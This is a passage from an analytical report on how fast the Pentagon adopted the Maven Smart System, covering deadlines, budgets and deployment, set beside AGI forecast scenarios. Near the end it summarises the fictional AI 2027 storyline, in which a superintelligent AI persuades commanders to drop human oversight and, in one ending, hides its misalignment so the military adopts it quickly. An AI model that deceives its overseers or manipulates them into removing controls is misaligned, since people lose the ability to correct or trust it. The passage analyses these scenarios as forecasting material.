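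- make the Pentagon's research and engineering office responsible for accepting the platform's security risk;
- move every MSS contract to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir;
- write a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's long-running effort to link sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the services and with allies.

The memo partly reversed the 2022 split. It would put MSS and the people paying for it back under one office, but NGA would apparently keep the computer-vision models. Manson told DefenseScoop that "in theory" nothing would change for NGA's part, but that this needed checking.

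CDAO was also a temporary home for MSS. Feinberg asked Michael, the research and engineering chief, to consider a single program manager for CJADC2, whose office might take over MSS permanently.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on 21 March that all 11 combatant commands were using MSS. The system had reached them all within 22 months of the May 2024 contract, which covered five commands, and just under nine years after Project Maven's founding.

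### Objections to the timetable

NGA had needed nine months to write the requirements and get the approvals for its models alone. Feinberg allowed less than seven months for a larger platform that forces were using in a war. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the timetable felt "aggressive for a program that has grown so substantially so quickly", and one former official feared that the rush would leave security flaws. Feinberg did let the research and engineering office change the timetable on his behalf if a task threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to troops.

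Only two of the 11 combatant commands clearly reassured DefenseScoop about the transition. Northern Command expected "no challenges or disruptions to current operations", and Transportation Command had no concerns. Central Command, which was fighting the war, and five others referred questions to the Pentagon. The remaining three said little or nothing. The lack of answers is not evidence of trouble, but other commands had more to lose from an interruption than the two that gave reassurances.

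Another worry was that making MSS permanent would harm it. Probasco thinks MSS succeeded because it had "very little structure" and would have grown more slowly if it had become a program of record earlier. Stanley's testimony to Congress partly supports this view. He said traditional programs of record had often delivered equipment that was obsolete on arrival, and were "built for scale" but not for speed. His office has tried to get both scale and speed by making MSS permanent while starting seven new "pacesetting" projects that copy features of the early Maven.

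Others were concerned about Palantir's position. Virginia Burger of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight said MSS would be as permanent as a Pentagon program can be, and urged scrutiny of the links between technology executives and the Trump administration. A former senior defense official supported Feinberg's proposals but warned that Palantir would be locked in for a decade if all the other platforms came to depend on MSS.

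### Whether MSS became a program of record on time

Neither the Pentagon nor the defense press appears to have confirmed that the department met the September deadline.

Sources differ on whether the memo itself made MSS a program of record. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported in May that Feinberg had "elevated" MSS to that status on 9 March, but on 14 May Stanley still described the change as a transition. In August a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, which suggests that some decisions were still open.

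Eight days before the deadline, Harper described the status as something Feinberg had ordered. Vincent described it the same way on 24 November, almost eight weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon's 13 November announcement that it was renaming CDAO, carried by Newsroom America, lists MSS among the office's "digital programs" but doesn't mention the status.

By May the department had planned money through 2031 for a budget line that pays mainly for MSS, and by August CDAO had an MSS program director. It is unclear whether officials moved all the contracts or finished the other tasks, so Feinberg's decision in March is the most that can be dated with confidence. The adoption lag of nine years and five months, from Maven's founding to program-of-record status for MSS, is therefore planned but not confirmed.

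### The 2027 budget requests

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for a budget line called Mission Command Applications. More than $1.5 billion of that is for expanding access to MSS. The line also pays for cloud computing, engineers who connect new data, and outside companies that build applications for MSS.

The larger figure, $2.3 billion, is in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. That figure covers MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a separate platform for managing battles. The two figures almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count much of the money twice. If the $2.3 billion includes the whole $1.5 billion, about $0.8 billion is left for the Joint Fires Network and any other MSS costs.

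Either sum would be a huge increase for the Mission Command Applications line, which was about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The 2027 request is more than eight times the 2026 amount, and the Pentagon plans to ask for at least another $1.9 billion in each of the four years after 2027.

The $1.5 billion for one year would also exceed the combined ceilings of the two existing MSS contracts, which run to 2029 and total about $1.37 billion. If most of the money is for Palantir, the Pentagon could spend it under those contracts only briefly before reaching their ceilings. The Army's agreement has a much higher ceiling of $10 billion.

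The $1.5 billion makes sense only if the Pentagon expects far more people to use MSS. Divided among 100,000 users, it is $15,000 each. Stanley told Congress that the question was now how to reach more than three million users, which would lower the figure to less than $500 each.

Congress had acted on the wider defense budget by the summer, but it is unclear how much either chamber would give MSS. The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill authorising defense programs on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill funding them on 24 June by a much closer vote, 34 to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). By September the House had proposed authorising $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon requested for selected weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but that figure does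 not show what would happen to MSS. Lawmakers were still considering additions to the authorisation bill on 3 December, the Washington Sun reported.

A late spending bill delayed NGA's takeover of Maven's models in 2022. Another would affect MSS more than most programs, because until it passed, the MSS budget line would normally stay near its 2026 level, about an eighth of the request.

### What remained unfinished

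MSS had made it easier to strike targets quickly, but the Pentagon was still poor at planning how long it could keep up the strikes. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. At the average pace of the 38 days, a 90-day war would involve about 31,000 targets and a 180-day war about 62,000. Each target would take at least one weapon, and often several. Commanders would have to know what they had in stock, what was on its way and what factories could deliver.

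Stanley told Harper's audience that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at linking its supply chains back to procurement and earlier stages. Supply-chain records are much harder to combine than drone feeds because they are scattered among the services and their suppliers, and some describe parts the government does not yet own.

The department had made some progress by May. The team behind the War Data Platform, a companion system to MSS, had connected databases that track air cargo and the evacuation of patients. CDAO was funding Indo-Pacific Command's work on a tool for planning supplies. European Command was turning MSS into a replacement for its older map of operations, and Stanley's office was working with the command on AI agents to automate parts of its staff work. In September Stanley said the department also wanted to add modelling and simulation to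 MSS so planners could test a decision before making it.

Access was still uneven. In August DefenseScoop asked whether every combatant command could get the latest technology through MSS, but a Pentagon official did not answer directly. The budget papers describe the existing systems as "fragmented deployments". Units with weak connections had particular trouble using a cloud platform, and the 2027 request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for them. CDAO was also installing computers linked to MSS near the fighting. Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had shown one reason to do this, although Stanley did not say whether any of those centres supported MSS.

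New applications faced a different delay. Stanley said the department could now choose some suppliers in days instead of months, but that the whole process, from inviting proposals to receiving an authority to operate, "could be 18 months". The Pentagon wanted to pay outside companies to fill gaps in MSS, and that wait would delay their products even if they finished the software quickly.

The links between the services, which the Pentagon had been working on since 2019, were further from completion. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the department had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. The services were duplicating each other's work, and rules restricted the data they could share. MSS can give them a common map but does not resolve which service may see another's data.

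During 2026 Pentagon leaders considered an office to combine MSS and Edge Data Mesh, another data-sharing system, into a new program for CJADC2. Colonel Molly Solsbury, the 18th Airborne Corps's former chief data officer, took on the work. Her appointment as MSS program director became public in August. By late November she had left the post, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Vincent, and several other senior jobs in the office were vacant.

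## What AGI scenarios assume about military adoption, compared with Maven

Several writers have published scenarios, with dates, for how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, might arrive and what would follow. Armed forces feature heavily in the best-known scenarios because a country that put AGI to military use before its rivals could gain a great advantage. Whether it could do so in time depends partly on how fast its defense department adopts new software, and Maven's dates are evidence of how fast that can happen.

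### A fictional contract in late 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027. By that December they are superintelligent, far outdoing people at every mental task.

In AI 2027, the Pentagon begins contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but its bureaucracy and procurement process slow integration. A footnote specifies an other transaction agreement, the kind of flexible contract that Maven used, but expresses no confidence in this detail. In January 2027, only ten Pentagon officials know what OpenBrain's newest model can do. By May, the contract requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance within two months.

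In August 2027 the fictional president asks whether it is safe to put the AIs into military command-and-control networks. According to another footnote, this step "hasn't happened yet", at least with the latest models. The military has tried older models for data analysis and surveillance.

The pace changes once the AI is superintelligent. In the darker of the story's two endings, OpenBrain starts using a model called Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By December, the top military leaders can talk to it directly, with separate copies on extra-secure computers for classified work. Many others in the military can choose from software it has designed.

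In AI 2027, Agent-5 has convinced the US military by mid-2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, and has promised an answer to them within a few months. Commanders put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and speed up its deployment. Both governments create special economic zones where they waive the usual rules, and by the end of the year the zones' factories are making a million robots a month. An appendix estimates that this buildup is about five times as fast as the conversion of American factories in the Second World War, but describes the figure as very uncertain.

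In the other ending, people keep control of the AI, but the military dates are similar. The zones are running by May 2028, and the Pentagon gets priority access to the new robots.

### How the scenario's dates have held up

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had traded some likelihood for detail, because a specific story, though less likely to come true than a vague one, gives people something to test. In a note they later added to the web version, they explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

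AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that ratio held from the scenario's publication onwards, the events it sets in December 2027 would slip to about the middle of 2029. The project's own timelines have since shortened slightly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

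The Pentagon, however, has adopted AI faster than it does in the story. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, matches the story's fictional contract to the one Anthropic signed in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. The fictional contract appears in the late 2026 chapter, though FutureSearch places it in early 2026, so the real one came more than a year earlier. By March 2026 US forces were using Claude in a war, reportedly through MSS, about 17 months before the fictional president worries about command networks. The comparison slightly overstates the Pentagon's lead, because the footnote concerns the latest models and nobody has published which version of Claude was in MSS.

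Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $4.3 billion in 2024 and $90.7 billion in 2026. Like the contract ceilings for MSS, these figures show how much the department wants to be able to buy, not how much AI it uses.

The scenario therefore does not overestimate how fast the Pentagon adopts AI up to this point. Its more demanding claims about military adoption all begin in December 2027.

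### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, expects AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence roughly a year later. He predicts that the US government will get involved as the race intensifies and will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as saying that superintelligence will be the country's "most important national defense project".

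*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage" because it would speed up every branch of science and technology, including weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the chapter, was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

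The date of 2027 or 2028 refers to the start of a government project. The matching event for Maven is Work's memo of April 2017, so Maven's record is mainly useful for judging the later stage, when the project would have something to hand over and troops would have to start using it. Maven took only about six months to go from the first working group to the memo, but the memo created an office of six people, so it is a poor guide to founding a national AGI project.

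Other forecasters expect AGI later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026, the community on Metaculus, a forecasting site, updated its forecast to an even chance of AGI arriving by 2033. A later arrival would give the military more years to prepare but would not by itself shorten the time it takes to put a finished product into use.

### The case for slow diffusion

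Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slower change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, first using those products and spreading them through the economy. Invention can be fast while the later stages are slow, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

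"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI because much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. The essay's reasoning can still be applied to Maven, but the essay does not claim that it would hold there.

Better AI would probably speed up the Maven tasks whose results analysts can check, such as identifying a tank in an image, more than those with no correct answer to check against, such as deciding whether to strike the tank.

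*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than ordinary technology. The two sides would interpret Maven's delays differently. Better AI might avoid delays that came from the software's limits, but delays that came from the way a large organisation works should largely recur, unless superintelligence could do the organisation's work for it.

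### GenAI.mil, a chatbot service that spread in months

The Pentagon has since run something close to a test of this. In August 2025, its research and engineering office took charge of the department's AI work. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) described the later plan to give commercial AI directly to users for office work as well as for war. GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial language models, opened in December 2025, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Its first model was Gemini, from Google, which had decided in 2018 to leave Maven.

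Emil Michael, who runs the research and engineering office, said in June 2026 that the number of personnel using such tools through the site had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million. That averages about 237,000 new users a month. MSS was gaining about 6,100 users a month that year and had just over 100,000 in September, nine years after Project Maven began.

*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the department's people were using AI despite the surge. The 1,775% compares June with the month the site opened, so almost any popular service would have shown a huge increase. The 1.5 million figure is more informative, but Michael was promoting the project, and the total may include people who tried the site once.

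GenAI.mil could spread faster than MSS because units have to do much less to adopt it. Users can open it in a browser and ask for help with a memo, without connecting their own data, rewriting a targeting procedure or training a whole staff to work from the same map. If an answer is poor, they usually lose only a few minutes.

Michael's figure of 1.5 million GenAI.mil users includes people like the official who could not connect the site's models to other programs and who worked much faster with Claude at home. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that counts of people who use a chatbot overstate its effect, because many use it for only a small part of their work. GenAI.mil is good evidence that the Pentagon can give a finished AI product to half its workforce within about six months, but it does not show that military work changed that quickly.

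### The same milestones side by side

The table sets intervals from Maven beside the nearest ones in the scenario. "Late 2026" means October to December, and "mid-2028" means June.

| Interval | Maven | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work to first trial by forces | 8 months (April to December 2017) | Under 10 months, with older models (late 2026 to August 2027) |
| Start of work to regular military use | 5 years for computer vision (2017 to 2022); about 16 months for Claude (2024 to 2026) | 18 to 20 months (late 2026 to mid-2028) |
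| New model to use on secure computers | 7 to 19 weeks (replacement of Claude in MSS, 2026) | About 1 month, for top leaders (November to December 2027) |
| First wide access to spread across the forces | 22 months to all 11 combatant commands (May 2024 to March 2026) | About 6 months until deployment speeds up (December 2027 to mid-2028) |
| Founding to permanent program status | 9 years 5 months for MSS, if the Pentagon met its deadline | No comparable date |

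The matches are rough. In the fourth row, for example, MSS had reached every command by the end of the interval, while Agent-5's rapid deployment was only beginning. The interval for replacing Claude also starts with an order to remove the old model, whereas the scenario's starts with the release of a new one. The last row is blank because the scenario's story does not depend on permanent status, and the blank does not imply that such status would come quickly.

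The second row is the most surprising because the scenario allows slightly more time between the first contract and heavy military use than the Pentagon took with Claude. But an extraordinary amount happens in the scenario during that time. OpenBrain's models go from useful assistants to superintelligence, and commanders go from trying out data analysis to letting AI act without them.

### Nine years, two years or a few weeks

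A forecaster using Maven to predict the speed of military adoption could choose any of three intervals from the table. The longest is at least 25 times the shortest, so the prediction depends largely on which one the forecaster chooses.

Maven took nine years and five months to go from founding to permanent status, but permanent status was a very late sign of adoption. By September 2026, US forces had been using MSS regularly in support of a war for more than four years. The nine years also include the time needed to label images, train detectors and invent a platform. This is the easiest figure to misuse, because comparing it with *AI 2027* seems to rule out any important military change before the late 2030s. It best fits claims about a new kind of system that the military would have to develop, test and pay for over many years.

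The scenario's robots and drones are the nearest example, and nine years could even be too short for them. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, an August 2026 paper, Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, finds that AI already has a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support. Steckler expects wider use to be harder, especially in machines that act on their own in the physical world. Maven also didn't require building factories. In the scenario, however, the speed comes from superintelligences designing the machines and directing the workers, and nothing in Maven's history tests that.

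Maven took 22 months to go from its first wide licence to every combatant command, which fits the claim that AI spreads through the armed forces in 2028. By May 2024 the software worked, several headquarters wanted it, and the remaining job was to get it to everyone else. If Agent-5 began spreading in December 2027 and took as long, it would reach the last command in October 2029. In the scenario, the US and China agree to end their arms build-up, also in 2029.

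The build-up would then be largely over before the last command had the AI meant to win it. But some commands would have had it much earlier, and the war with Iran showed that one well-equipped command can do a lot before the rest catch up. According to CSIS, features still in development in 2024 were in widespread use in every service by 2026, so new functions also seem to take about two years to spread. Reaching every command is still limited adoption, since only 3% to 4% of Pentagon personnel had become MSS users by September 2026.

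The shortest interval, the 7 to 19 weeks the Pentagon needed to replace Claude in MSS, is the relevant comparison for the claim that military leaders get Agent-5 a month after its release inside OpenBrain. Counting from mid-November 2027, they would get it between early January and late March 2028, so the scenario's date of December 2027 is only somewhat fast.

That holds because OpenBrain already has a contract, cleared staff and earlier models in the Pentagon. Without them, a better estimate of the delay would be the 16 months that followed the announcement that Claude was on classified networks, and the leaders would wait until March 2029. Serving a few dozen senior people is also much easier than serving 100,000. GenAI.mil is a closer match than anything in MSS for the scenario's other December claim, that many people in the military can choose from a menu of AI products.

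### Weak technology or a slow institution

The 18th Airborne Corps began its exercises with MSS about 41 months after Maven's founding. For most of that time, Maven had only detectors that often failed and no screen of its own to show their results. Soldiers had a platform they could use for the remaining 72 months before the September 2026 deadline, nearly two-thirds of the 113-month total.

This division is only a rough guide to what caused the delays. The Pentagon's old computers and scattered video archives also slowed adoption in the first period, and would have done so even with a better detector. The software was still improving in the second period, when the team had to retrain it to find tanks in snow.

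Cases where only one of the two factors was weak are more useful. Palantir's software for tracking roadside bombs contained no AI, but intelligence staff in Afghanistan adopted it within weeks in 2011. The Pentagon also moved quickly with GenAI.mil, another product that was ready. Both cases suggest that better technology would have made Maven's early phase much shorter.

The Marine Corps is the opposite case. Better detectors would have done little to shorten its two-year wait for general access to MSS.

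A scenario that begins with excellent AI can therefore leave out most of Maven's first three and a half years, but there is much less reason to leave out the 22 months the Pentagon spent mainly distributing software that already worked.

### How typical Maven is

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes a "scaling trap" in which large organisations run impressive pilots that never spread. It counts the Pentagon among these organisations and criticises the department for treating AI as a set of research projects. Maven is known because it escaped this trap, so its dates are weak evidence about the programs that did not.

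Suppose the Pentagon starts ten similar projects. Nine end within three years without regular users, and the tenth is adopted after nine years. Someone who looked only at the tenth would conclude that adoption takes nine years, when most of the projects were never adopted. These numbers are invented because no public list of the Pentagon's failed AI pilots is complete enough to provide real ones.

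Maven also had help that few programs get. Its first chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and nine years later another deputy secretary ordered the department to make MSS permanent. Kurilla backed it at the 18th Airborne Corps and then at Central Command, which came to need it for a war. Suppliers worked at a loss. An ordinary program that started in 2017 would probably have been adopted more slowly.

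A program that starts today might move faster than Maven, even if Maven was fast for its time, because it can reuse much of what Maven paid for. That includes labelled images, connections to data and a platform that has already passed security review. Claude, for example, could use the existing map and 100,000 accounts.

A favoured program like Maven is the right comparison for these scenarios, because both the government project that Aschenbrenner predicts and the fictional OpenBrain contract would have the president's attention. But that means Maven's pace is close to the best the Pentagon has managed with an AI system for targeting, so a scenario with faster adoption needs a reason for the extra speed.

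### Whether better AI would clear its own path

More capable AI could do some of the work that delayed Maven, such as labeling images, writing code to connect old databases, preparing documents for security reviews and teaching new users. Coding agents already do comparable work in industry.

AI would save less time on waits that end only when a person decides something, such as when a government official accepts the security risk or Congress passes the budget. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that a new application could need 18 months from the first call for proposals to its authority to operate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 of those months are work that AI could do and 8 are waits for officials, funding or secure computers. AI that did the work ten times as fast would cut the total to 9 months, and AI that did it instantly would still leave 8.

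*AI 2027* deals with those waits differently. In its story, people give up the rules, partly because they fear China and partly because Agent-5, a superintelligent AI, is very persuasive. Fear of China already influences the Pentagon. Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution* quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

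Maven's history shows that pressure from above works, within limits. In 2022 the Biden administration relaxed its rules on sharing intelligence with Ukraine twice within about two months. In 2026 a presidential order got Claude removed from MSS in under five months, while the platform was in use in a war. But the rest of the department missed its six-month limit for removing Anthropic's products by up to a month, and nobody has confirmed that the Pentagon met Feinberg's deadline for making MSS permanent. The scenario depends on urgent orders producing results in months, as they have before, but while the AI is changing every few weeks.

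Greater AI capability can also create new obstacles to adoption. In 2017, nobody argued about whether Maven's detectors might read the whole country's social media posts, because the detectors could barely tell a rock from a building. Claude could do much more, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the department gave up a model it was already using. The president in *AI 2027* hesitates for a similar reason when he wonders whether the AIs are really on his side. In the scenario's darker ending, the AIs are not on his side, but the military adopts them quickly because they hide this well.
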